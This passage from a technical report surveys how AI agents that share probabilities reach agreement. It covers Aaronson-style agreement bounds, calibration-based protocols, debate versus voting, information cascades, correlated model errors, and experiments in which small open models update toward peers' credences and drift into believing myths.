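messages. To come within 25 percentage points with 75% probability, they need at most 64. To come within 10 points with 90% probability, they need at most 1,000. The bound doesn't depend on how much the agents know, so two agents that have each read a million files need no more messages than two that have read ten.

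The proof uses the surprising fact that if you share a prior with someone, you should expect their next probability to equal, on average, the one you just gave them. Suppose they tell you 5% and you reply with 90%. Their next number might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else they know, but you should expect it to average 90%, not to fall halfway between 5% and 90%. In the patches example, the coding agent replies 70% half the time and 90% the other half when the second model reports 80%, so its replies average 80%.

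The replies to any given probability average out to that probability, so with each message the average square of the agents' probabilities rises by exactly the average squared gap between the message and the reply. For the patches, the average squared gap is 0.01, and the average square rises from 0.64 to 0.65. As long as the agents are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message adds more than δε². The average square of a probability can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

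Aaronson shows that the agents don't need to send exact probabilities. Each can send just "high", "low" or "medium", relative to what an outsider who had followed the conversation would estimate. The bound keeps the same form, but the constant in his proof rises from 1 to 3,072, and he did not try to reduce it. He also constructs cases in which the ordinary exchange needs close to 1/ε² messages, because each message settles one disagreement and creates another. In those cases, a different protocol in which the agents add noise to what they send needs only two messages.

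The theorem has two limits that matter for AI agents. First, the probability 1 − δ comes from the agents' own prior, so the theorem guarantees only that both agents *expect* to agree. If the prior is badly wrong, they may not agree. Second, the agents must do a huge amount of calculation. Aaronson gives a method by which agents with limited computing power can imitate perfect reasoners, but he accepts that it isn't practical. Its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 in the 64-message example.

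### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose a patch breaks the build if exactly one of two settings is on, a condition called "exclusive or" (XOR). The coding agent can see one setting, the second model can see the other, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Whatever each of them sees, it gives the patch a 50% probability of being safe. They agree immediately, and exchanging more probabilities won't change either estimate. If they instead told each other whether their settings were on, both would know for certain whether the patch is safe.

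Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis say it is rare for agents to agree on something other than the pooled answer, and in one sense they are right. If the second model's setting were on 51% of the time, the coding agent would give the patch either 49% or 51%, depending on its own setting, and the second model could infer the coding agent's setting from the number. But this works only if the agents report exact probabilities and interpret them exactly. A language model that rounds to the nearest 5% would say 50% in both cases, so the second model could not infer the setting.

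*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that agreement does pool what the agents know when their pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Two copies of the same test log are an extreme example, because the second copy adds nothing. The two settings are complements, because each is useless alone but together they are decisive.

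The value of evidence here is how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast. Frongillo and colleagues require that the coding agent's evidence be worth no more to someone who knows the second model's evidence than to someone who doesn't. This must hold at the start and after any messages that narrow down what each agent might have seen. In the example with two settings, the condition fails because the coding agent's evidence is worth 1/4 to someone who knows the other setting and nothing to someone who doesn't.

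When the condition holds, agents whose estimates are close to each other are also close to the pooled answer. If the average squared gap between their estimates is at most 4ε, the average squared distance from either estimate to the pooled answer is at most 10ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this a weak guarantee. To ensure a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, the estimates would typically have to match to within about 0.006 of a point. The bound therefore guarantees very little when agents report round numbers, though real exchanges may do much better.

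Frongillo and colleagues also point out that squared distance is a poor measure of agreement about rare disasters. If one agent gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 100 and another gives it 1 in 10 billion, the squared distance between their probabilities is tiny, even though they plainly disagree. Similar results hold for a wide family of measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which these two agents are far apart.

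Complements are probably common when coding agents read different files. Whether a function call works depends on both the file that contains the call and the file that defines the function, and each file can look fine on its own. If two agents each read one of these files and both report a 95% probability that the code is safe, they may have agreed without either checking whether the files work together.

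### Calibration in place of perfect rationality

Nobody can verify that a language model has the right prior and updates on it perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces these assumptions with a condition that one can check against a record. The setting is a long series of cases, such as the patients of a doctor who works with a predictive model. In each case, the two parties take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

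The condition is called conversation calibration. Write p_k for the message in round k, and p_(k−1) for the message it answers. Conversation calibration requires that

P(A | p_k, p_(k−1)) = p_k

in every round. Each message must therefore be cross-calibrated with the one before it. Take all the cases in which the second model said 80% and the coding agent then replied 70%. The patch must turn out to be safe in 70% of them. If the coding agent had stubbornly replied 40%, its message would have failed, because 70% of those patches are safe. If it had copied the 80%, it would have failed too.

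An agent can meet the condition of conversation calibration without taking the whole conversation into account. Suppose the agents round their probabilities to the nearest tenth, so there are 11 possible messages. Each round has only 121 combinations of message and reply to check, whereas there are 14,641 possible conversations of four messages. A perfect Bayesian with the correct prior would be calibrated on all of those conversations, so conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than perfect Bayesian reasoning.

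Conversation calibration is still enough to recover Aaronson's bound. If both parties are conversation-calibrated over enough cases, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of the cases. Their final predictions are also more accurate than the ones either party started with. For example, suppose one agent reports 80%, the coding agent replies with 70%, and the event occurs in 70% of such cases. The reply's average Brier penalty is lower by the square of the gap, or 0.01. Every substantial disagreement lowers the average penalty in this way, and the penalty can't fall below zero, so such disagreements can't continue indefinitely.

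Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that makes any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. The bound on the number of rounds applies only if the other party meets this condition too. The method extends to more than two parties, and one of them can act as a hub. The hub must be calibrated with respect to each of the others, but they need to be calibrated only with respect to the hub. The algorithm learns from outcomes, which could be a problem for a coding agent because it may never find out whether an unmerged patch was safe.

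In a variant, the parties exchange their choices of action instead of probabilities, and they stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own. Under a suitable version of the calibration condition, this takes at most 1/(δε) rounds, however many possible outcomes there are.

None of these results rules out the XOR problem, since two agents that always say 50% about the two settings are perfectly conversation-calibrated. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, studies when the parties also pool their information. Its main condition is that if some rule using both parties' information predicts better than a constant guess, then some rule using only one party's information must also do so, at least slightly. XOR violates this condition because neither setting alone helps with the prediction.

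They also require more of each message than calibration. Among the cases with a given message and reply, the reply must be at least as accurate as any rule in a chosen class that the speaker could have applied to its own information. If both requirements hold, the agents eventually predict as well as the best rule in a chosen class that can use both agents' information. For perfect Bayesians with a shared prior, the researchers prove that the prediction the agents agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear rule, which adds up the two agents' information with fixed weights. This holds however the agents' evidence is related. It is consistent with XOR, where the best linear rule is to say 50% every time.

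### Sending probabilities or sending actions

If agents can reach agreement just by naming actions, it may seem pointless to send probabilities. Shi and colleagues show what the shorter messages can lose. In their main example, which they call chained parity, the agents hold a series of coin flips, each recorded as +1 or −1. With three flips, the coding agent holds b₁ and b₃, and the second model holds b₂. The probability that merging is the right action is

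p* = 0.5 + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃.

Each term after the first depends on both agents' flips, so neither agent can calculate p* alone. Suppose the flips are +1, −1 and +1. Then p* is 0.5 + 0.20 − 0.15 − 0.10, or 45%, and the agents shouldn't merge.

| Speaker | Message if they send probabilities | Message if they send actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 70% | Merge |
| Second model | 55% | Merge |
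| Coding agent | 45% | Merge |

The second model can infer from the coding agent's 70% that b₁ is +1, so it can work out b₁b₂ and replies with 55%. It would have replied with 85% if b₂ had been +1, so the coding agent can infer b₂ and calculate p* exactly. But if the agents send only actions, the second model sends "merge" whether its probability is 55% or 85%, and the coding agent gets no information from the reply. In this example, agents that send only actions settle on the wrong action in a quarter of cases.

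Shi and colleagues prove that this holds for a chain of any length. When the agents send probabilities, every message adds one more flip until they have pooled everything. The expected Brier penalty falls in each round by the square of that round's weight, here 0.04, then 0.0225, then 0.01. When the agents send actions and the first weight is larger than the second, every message repeats the first flip. They also trained small neural networks to play both versions over five rounds. The networks that sent probabilities closely followed the theoretical curve, while those that sent actions stalled.

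The proof for probabilities requires every sequence of flips to lead to a different number, so that each message encodes everything revealed so far. It also depends on the first term. The product b₁b₂ is an XOR of two flips, so the coding agent can reveal b₁ only because b₁ also matters by itself. If the weight of 0.20 were zero, both agents would start at 50% and stay there. The example therefore proves that probabilities *can* carry far more information than actions, but not that they usually do.

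### Correcting distorted reports

A code like this breaks down if the sender distorts its numbers. Shi and colleagues consider two distortions that researchers have often found in language models: confidence that is too high or too low, and a pull towards whatever the previous speaker said. If p_k is the probability the speaker should report, it actually reports

0.5 + c(p_k − 0.5) + λ(p_(k−1) − 0.5).

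The speaker is overconfident if c is above 1 and underconfident if c is below 1. A positive λ measures how strongly the previous message anchors the speaker.

Suppose c is 0.5 and λ is 1 in the example. When the second model should report 55%, it reports 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 72.5%. The coding agent expects either 55% or 85% from an accurate partner, and 72.5% is closer to 85%. It therefore infers that b₂ is +1 and arrives at 95%, when the correct probability is 45%. Smaller distortions can be harmless, because the coding agent still picks the right number from the two it expects, but past a certain threshold it infers the wrong value of b₂.

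Anyone with a record of earlier exchanges could correct the error. The record would show that when the coding agent reported 70% and the second model replied with 72.5%, merging was right only 55% of the time. They could then replace 72.5% with 55% without knowing c or λ, or even that the second model is anchored. The correction has to use both reports, because the same reply may mean something different after 30% than after 70%.

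The general procedure needs a set of cases with known answers. In each round:

1. The speaker gives a raw probability, based on its own information and the previous corrected message.
2. A small statistical model learns to predict the right answer from just two inputs, the raw probability and the previous corrected message. A proper scoring rule grades its predictions.
3. The small model's prediction replaces the raw probability as the message, and the next round begins.

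With enough data, this recovers the correct probability exactly for chained parity, provided that different probabilities still produce different reports after any given message. It can't recover information that a speaker never sent, so if the second model only repeated the coding agent's number (c = 0 and λ = 1), no correction could recover b₂.

### Tests with mazes

Shi and colleagues tested these ideas on a game in which two agents guide a marker through a maze on a six-by-six grid. Only one path from the top left corner to the bottom right is correct. Each agent sees a random half of the squares, and together they see all of them. The agents exchange four messages before each move, and one wrong move ends the game.

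They first used small networks they had trained on mazes. Exchanging probabilities worked better than exchanging actions, and the success rate rose over the four rounds. On one difficult move, the first message gave 49% to going right and 39% to going down. The partner's reply gave 89% to down, the correct move, and the third message gave it 99%. When the researchers deliberately distorted the probabilities, performance collapsed and got worse from round to round. Recalibration recovered nearly all of the loss when it used both the current and the previous message.

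They then ran the same game with four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on 30 mazes with 10 runs each. Exchanging stated probabilities instead of actions gave only slightly better results for GPT-4.1-mini, and similar or worse results for the other three models. The researchers then fitted the recalibration procedure on 100 other mazes. For every model, the recalibrated probabilities at least doubled the average success rate after four rounds compared with the raw stated probabilities.

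When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano received their partner's full response instead of just probabilities, they solved almost no mazes in any round. GPT-5.4-nano can solve more than 85% of the mazes when it is given the whole grid, so the difficulty seems to be combining the two agents' information.

The doubling is less impressive than it sounds, because the path has at least ten moves, every one must be right, and small gains in accuracy per move multiply. An agent pair that gets 80% of its moves right will complete a ten-move maze about 11% of the time, and raising that 80% to 86% doubles its success rate. The models also still succeeded far less often than the small trained networks. The researchers prompted the models to hurry and capped their reasoning at 2,048 tokens, so the same models might do better under other conditions.

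Some of the improvement came from correcting forecasts that favoured unlikely moves, rather than from finer adjustments to the probabilities. Because the goal is always at the bottom right, the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues tried a crude correction that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with 50% for down and 50% for right, and didn't change the others. This worked about as well as the full recalibration for GPT-5.4-nano, but the full recalibration did slightly better for GPT-5 after several rounds. So only the GPT-5 result suggests that a language model used the finer information in its partner's corrected probabilities.

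### How well calibrated the models' reports are

The maze study also gives some direct evidence on calibration in models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-4.1-mini's stated probabilities were overconfident, both in the opening message and in the reply to it. Running the model ten times and counting its answers gave better results in the second round, when all ten runs often agreed and were usually right. GPT-5.4-nano's stated probabilities were comparatively well calibrated, but its counts were highly overconfident except when all ten runs agreed. Shi and colleagues suggest that later training, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, may have made GPT-5.4-nano commit too firmly to one move. A receiver therefore can't assume that either way of getting a probability from a model is always more reliable.

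The overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in coding agents supports the same conclusion. But a poorly calibrated model can still rank cases well. Recalibration is most useful for such a model because its probabilities are wrong in a consistent way. If the probabilities barely distinguish good moves from bad ones, recalibration does little more than correct their average.

Calibration within a conversation is also harder to measure than ordinary calibration. Shi and colleagues grouped forecasts by the probabilities that both agents gave to all four moves, with each probability rounded into one of ten bands. This allows far more groups than there are moves in a run, which has at most a few hundred, so many groups probably contain a single forecast. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% looks badly wrong when compared with one outcome. All four models scored much better on this measure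 after recalibration, but part of the gain may have come from the corrected forecasts falling into fewer, larger groups.

The researchers fitted a separate correction for each round, using mazes of the same size and layout as the test mazes. To use this method on real patches, a coding agent would need the outcomes of many similar patches that it had already discussed with the same partner, and it might have to start again whenever a developer updated either model.

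## Keeping judgements separate and combining them once

A coding agent that can't collect such a record could instead keep its judgement to itself during the work. A vote or an average then combines all the agents' answers once at the end.

The main argument for keeping judgements separate is that independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five agents each judge patches correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of them will be right 84% of the time. If the other four simply copied the first, the majority would be right only 70% of the time, although the vote would always be unanimous. Separate answers are also easier to combine, because no agent's report already includes another's judgement. A split vote is also a useful warning that the question is hard.

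### How the first few choices can mislead everyone else

In 1992 two separate papers, one by the economist Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, showed how a group can go wrong when its members see each other's choices. Suppose a patch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and agents judge it one after another. Each agent sees what all the earlier agents chose and runs a private test that gives the right verdict two times in three. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it goes with its own test.

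The first agent follows its test. The second agent also follows its own test, because the two tests either agree or balance out. The first two choices therefore reveal the results of the first two tests. If both are "unsafe", the third agent will choose "unsafe" whatever its own test shows, since one test can't outweigh two. The fourth agent learns nothing from that choice, so it is in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. Economists call this an information cascade.

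The first two tests are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents are effectively starting again. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so one sequence in five settles on the wrong answer, however many agents follow. If agents with balanced evidence tossed a coin, two sequences in seven would settle on the wrong answer. A vote among seven agents who kept their judgements separate would be more reliable than a cascade of a thousand. A vote among 11 would be wrong 12% of the time, and a vote among 101 less than once in a thousand times.

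Honest credences would prevent this, provided that everyone understands what they contain. After two "unsafe" tests, the third agent announces 33% for "safe" if its own test says "safe" and 11% if it doesn't, so the fourth agent can tell which it was. Here is what happens when a patch is safe but the first two tests are wrong:

| Agent | Its own test | Choice, if agents see only choices | Credence in "safe", if agents read earlier credences correctly | Credence in "safe", if agents count every earlier credence as new evidence |
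|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | Safe | Unsafe | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | Safe | Unsafe | 50% | 6% |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 67% | 0.4% |
| 6 | Safe | Unsafe | 80% | 0.002% |

In the last column, each agent multiplies the odds from its own test by the odds in every earlier report. This counts earlier tests more than once, so from the second agent onwards the first test has as much weight as all the others combined. If the first test is wrong, which happens one time in three, the group can at best end up undecided. Once a later test is also wrong, the group permanently favours the wrong answer. This is worse than a cascade of choices, and the agents end up almost certain.

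### Whether debate improves on a vote

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. A vote usually decides the final answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested how much of the benefit comes from the debate and how much from the vote by comparing nine versions of debate with a vote on the initial answers, using five copies of a small open-weight model on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting averaged 76.9% accuracy, the best version of debate 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.9% and 62.0%.

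Voting's lead over debate with Qwen comes entirely from two mathematics tests. On simple arithmetic, voting scored 99%, while the version of debate with the best overall average scored 76%. On the other five benchmarks, that version beat voting by 70.3% to 69.1%. With Llama, voting still led on those five. Voting also matched or slightly beat debate on the two benchmarks that the researchers tried with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they gave the smaller Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate beat voting on medical questions by 84% to 82%, but lost on mathematics.

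To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's opinion as an urn of balls, each marked with an answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with five balls, three of them marked with the right answer. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so each urn will then have an average of six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. A particular debate may raise the proportion to 80% or lower it to 40%, but the average stays the same. The proportion is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value.

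The result holds only if an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This is true of copies of one model that start with the same opinions and see all the answers. In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed about the same from round to round, as the theory predicts. A vote after the debate can still be less accurate than a vote before it, because the answers are no longer independent.

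The proof doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so it would work equally well for any wrong answer. The agents in the model only count answers. They can't recognize a good argument, and they don't weigh a peer's answer by its likelihood ratio. In the patch example, agents that read each other's credences correctly do improve. On average, the first assigns the truth a probability of 56%, and the second assigns it 60%. So the theorem describes agents that imitate each other, and the experiments suggest that small models come fairly close to doing this.

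Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, keep the urn model and make two changes. First, they sample ten answers and start the debate from five chosen to be as varied as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1-8B. Second, each agent states its confidence from 0 to 10, and more confident answers add more weight to the urns. If three agents are right with confidence 8 and two are wrong with confidence 4, the right answer gets 24 of the 32 new units of weight, or 75%, instead of the 60% it would get if all answers counted equally. Zhu and colleagues prove that if confidence is higher on average for right answers, the expected belief in the right answer rises during the debate.

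To meet that condition, they trained the models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. The reward combined a point for a right answer with a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence. With both changes, debate beat voting on every test for both models, by 0.2 to 7 points.

This shows that a group of models can do better than a simple vote, but it doesn't show how much confidence contributes. The main comparison leaves out a fairer baseline, which is a vote among the trained models. Training Llama to pick the best answer, with no reward for calibration, produced nearly the same scores on two of the tests. Varied starting answers helped on most tests without any training, but on the full MMLU test they left both models more than two points below voting, possibly because choosing varied answers discards votes. If six of ten answers agree and the other four all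 differ, the most varied set of five contains each distinct answer once.

### Revising alone or with peers

A debate also gives each agent more chances to think, which could help even if the other agents contributed nothing. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two effects. Ten copies of a model answered each question and revised their answers twice before a final vote. In one condition, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In another, it got the same instructions to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In a third, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote on hard sets of mathematics and science questions:

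| Model and test | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, science | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, science | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Revising alone beat debate in every row, and debate used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens. Stated confidence was nearly useless as a guide to correctness. In the mathematics debates, Qwen's confidence averaged 98%, but it was right only 56% of the time, and it was only 2.4 percentage points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. An untrained model like this barely meets the condition in Zhu and colleagues' theorem.

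Some results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The first row uses 1,017 problems, but the others use only 100 each. The differences between debate and revising alone for Llama are not statistically significant. Ministral's collapse in mathematics may be mostly an artefact of the 350-token limit on each answer, because reading their peers' reasoning led the agents to write more than would fit. Bertalanič and Fortuna found this problem in the science test too and raised the limit there.

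Newer evidence, however, favours debate. In Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, three copies of a model debated multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each group had kept its first vote. Over 6,525 debates, this would have saved 251 right answers that debate lost but given up 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. Keeping the first vote would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer were at least 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction.

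Some of that difference comes from how ties were broken in the first vote. If all three agents gave different answers, the researchers took the first in alphabetical order, so some of the "majorities" that debate corrected were arbitrary. In 12 further settings, Li and colleagues also compared debate with having each agent revise its answer alone. Revising alone was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate if ties counted as wrong. When ties earned partial credit, it ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate, so reading peers' answers mostly helped the agents to break ties. With gpt-oss-20b, debate raised the number of right answers from 1,384 to 1,465 out of 2,000, and revising alone raised it to 1,439, which is about two thirds of the same improvement.

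Collecting separate answers before any debate begins also seems worthwhile. In a smaller set of debates where most of the group started with the right answer, Li and colleagues used disagreement among the first answers to predict which groups would lose that correct majority. In 88% of comparisons between a group that lost it and one that kept it, this method ranked the group that lost it as more at risk.

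All the agents in these experiments saw the same question, so none had evidence that the others lacked, which favours voting. In the maze experiments, by contrast, each agent saw half of the squares. Voting on separate answers couldn't have given either agent the missing half, while recalibrated exchange let them share some of it. A coding agent whose partner has read different files is in much the same position, and it can share what it has read without sharing its verdict.

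### Confident senders and repeated messages

Agents can communicate too much even when they have separate evidence. In *The Cost of Consensus* (not the Bertalanič and Fortuna paper with the same main title), Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) simulated four simple agents searching a grid of 2,500 cells for a hidden target. Each agent saw only the cells near it, kept a probability for every cell, and moved towards the most likely one. When an agent received messages, it added the senders' probabilities to its own, giving more weight to senders whose probabilities were concentrated on a few cells. In the results below, a search succeeded if two agents reached the target within 200 steps.

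| What the agents sent | Messages per search | Searches that succeeded | Failed searches that ended with nearly identical beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40% | – |
| Their best guess, at every step | 1,856 | 39% | 96% |
| Their five likeliest cells with probabilities, at every step | 1,537 | 64% | 99% |
| The same five cells, but only after a marked change in their uncertainty | 19 | 73% | 6% |

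Farr and colleagues call the failures in the last column malignant epistemic herding. Once one agent becomes confident about the wrong cell, its messages make the others more confident in that cell, and their own messages then carry more weight. Agents that send messages at every step keep adding the same evidence, as in the last column of the patch example. This repetition was the main cause of the failures. Weighting confident senders more heavily can't be the whole cause, because the agents that sent only 19 messages used the same weights.

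The simulation supports sending fewer messages rather than none, since agents that sent probabilities at every step still succeeded much more often than agents that sent nothing. It doesn't test pooling once at the end, because the silent agents never combined what they knew. The measure of herding is broad, since it counts any failed search in which the agents' beliefs were similar, whether they were confident about the wrong cell or had run out of time. The agents also had perfect sensors and a fixed rule for combining beliefs, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models.

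### When separate answers share their errors

The case for voting assumed that mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for language models trained on much the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They used public leaderboard results for 71 models on Helm and 349 on Hugging Face. On Helm, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

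Using models from different companies helps only a little. Two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 points more often on Helm and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, after the researchers controlled for accuracy and other factors. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore makes each vote more accurate but the votes less independent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and nothing in the pattern suggests that newer, more accurate ones are more independent.

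Some of the agreement may arise because a wrong option can tempt anyone, or because the answer key is mistaken and two models that are right appear to share an error. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Part of that difference is legitimate because some applicants fit the job badly, but a rejected applicant still gets far fewer than 20 independent chances.

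Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve, however many agents take part. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time, but on half of all patches they all rely on the same judgement and are right or wrong together. A majority is then right 77% of the time, instead of the 84% it would reach if their errors were independent, and even a thousand agents couldn't get above 85%. A debate wouldn't remove this limit, since no agent would object to a mistake they all shared. Shared errors also distort grading when one model judges another's work. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked a wrong answer as right when they had made the same mistake.

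A developer could try to reduce the overlap by giving the agents different evidence. For example, one agent could run the tests while another reads the code that calls the changed function. Their errors would then depend less on habits they share from training, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

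## How language-model agents respond to each other's probabilities

Every approach except keeping the agent's judgement separate assumes that the agent gives a report roughly the right weight. When the second model in the original example reports 80%, the coding agent should move from 40% to 70%, three quarters of the way to the reported number. A language model that stayed at 40% or jumped to 95% would gain little from the report, however reliable the second model was.

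### How far a model moves towards a peer

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight open-weight models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, changed their probabilities in response to another participant's. Each exchange began with a claim, such as "Bats are blind", and a chat history in which the model appeared to have already given the claim a certain probability. A message then gave the other participant's probability. Dhayalkar read the model's updated probability from its token probabilities instead of having it write out a number.

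The model's planted credence and the peer's could each be 5, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80 or 95%, which makes 49 combinations. There were 45 claims (15 true ones, 15 popular myths and 15 open questions) and four wordings of the peer's message, so each model went through 8,820 exchanges. Each model also had 315 trials in which it reconsidered its estimate without a peer. Across all eight models, there were 73,080 trials, including the exchanges with a peer.

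Dhayalkar summarized each exchange by a weight:

λ = (new credence − old credence) / (peer's credence − old credence).

A model that ignores the peer has a λ of 0, and one that adopts the peer's number has a λ of 1. The coding agent's move from 40% to 70% has a λ of 0.75. A negative λ means the model moved away from the peer's number. In DeGroot's classic model, λ is always between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on how the peer words its message. If two agents in that model give each other equal weight, their average credence never changes.

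None of the eight models behaved like this. In the table, "drift" is the average change, in percentage points, in two agents' mean credence after each has heard from the other. The last column gives results from the simulations described below.

| Model | Moved away from the peer | Drift on true claims | Drift on myths | Simulated populations came to believe myths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22% | +22.9 | +24.8 | Yes |
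| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19% | +10.0 | +9.6 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | +0.3 | −7.0 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | +6.9 | −2.5 | In 83% of runs |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13% | +10.2 | −1.5 | In 88% of runs |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | +10.7 | −4.0 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | +18.7 | −8.8 | No |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | +5.0 | −8.4 | No |

The first column covers only exchanges in which the two credences were at least 30 points apart, because λ is unstable when they are close. Over all exchanges, the models' final credences fell outside the range between the two credences 22 to 68% of the time. Much of this was drift that also occurred when the models reconsidered without a peer. After allowing for that drift, the share was 38% for the smallest model and 4 to 13% for the others.

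### When moving away from a peer is right

Dhayalkar correctly presents these results as failures of the classical theory of averaging, but a model that doesn't average may still be reasoning well. Suppose two agents started at 50% and then gathered separate evidence, which took the receiver to 95% and the peer to 65%. The peer's report is mild evidence for the claim, so the receiver should multiply its odds of 19 by the peer's odds of about 1.9 and rise to about 97%. The new credence is outside the range between the original two and gives a λ of about −0.07, so the update would count as moving away from the peer.

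Across all 49 combinations, the same multiplicative rule gives a result outside the range between the two credences in 18 (37%), which are the cases where both credences are above 50% or both are below it. Before any allowance for drift, the answers of five of the eight models fell outside the range 34 to 41% of the time. This count therefore can't distinguish a good receiver from a bad one, though the similar rates don't show that the models were multiplying odds.

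Multiplying the odds justifies much less of the movement away from peers. When the credences are at least 30 points apart, a receiver following this rule moves away from the peer only if it is at 95% and hears 65%, or is at 5% and hears 35%. These two cases make up less than 7% of such combinations, and seven of the eight models moved away more often than that. A receiver that expected most claims of this kind to be false would count lower reported probabilities as evidence for the claim, and could reasonably move away more often. But the models had no information about whether the other participant had separate evidence, and if it didn't, multiplying the odds would be a mistake.

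A model may also move away from a peer's probability because it can already answer correctly. For example, if the chat history gives the model's probability for "Bats are blind" as 20%, the peer reports 65% and the model then answers 5%, the model has moved away from the peer but closer to the truth. Drift can be harmless for the same reason. Llama's credences rose by 19 points on true claims and fell by 9 points on myths, and both changes made them more accurate.

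The two smallest Qwen models raised their probabilities about as much for myths as for true claims. Recovering knowledge through the exchange would justify a rise only for the true claims, so these models were becoming more confident in whatever claim was under discussion.

### Groups that talk themselves into myths

A small drift can become large if it accumulates over many rounds. If each round raised a group's average credence by 2 percentage points, the group would go from 30% to 100% in 35 rounds without anyone providing evidence.

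Dhayalkar had groups of 12 language-model agents exchange their probabilities for four claims over eight rounds. The claims were that water expands when it freezes, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, that humans use only 10% of their brains, and one about American passports. Running thousands of these agents would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar fitted a rule to each model's measured responses and used it to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds, with each agent hearing from one random neighbour per round.

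The simulated populations of four of the eight models came to believe the two myths. The real groups of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B agreed with their simulations, ending at average credences of 73% and 79% in the myths, while Llama's groups ended at 14%. Larger models were not necessarily less susceptible, since Qwen2.5-7B accepted the myths that Qwen2.5-3B rejected. But the 3B model's real groups also ended below 50% on the true claim that water expands when it freezes, so the model seems to have been generally doubtful rather than well informed.

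Changing which agents could talk to each other had little effect, moving a real group's final credence in the myths by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Wording could also have a large effect. Across all four claims, the simulated population of Qwen2.5-7B ended at an average credence of 76% when peers just stated their estimates, and 48% when peers gave the same numbers with a declaration of certainty.

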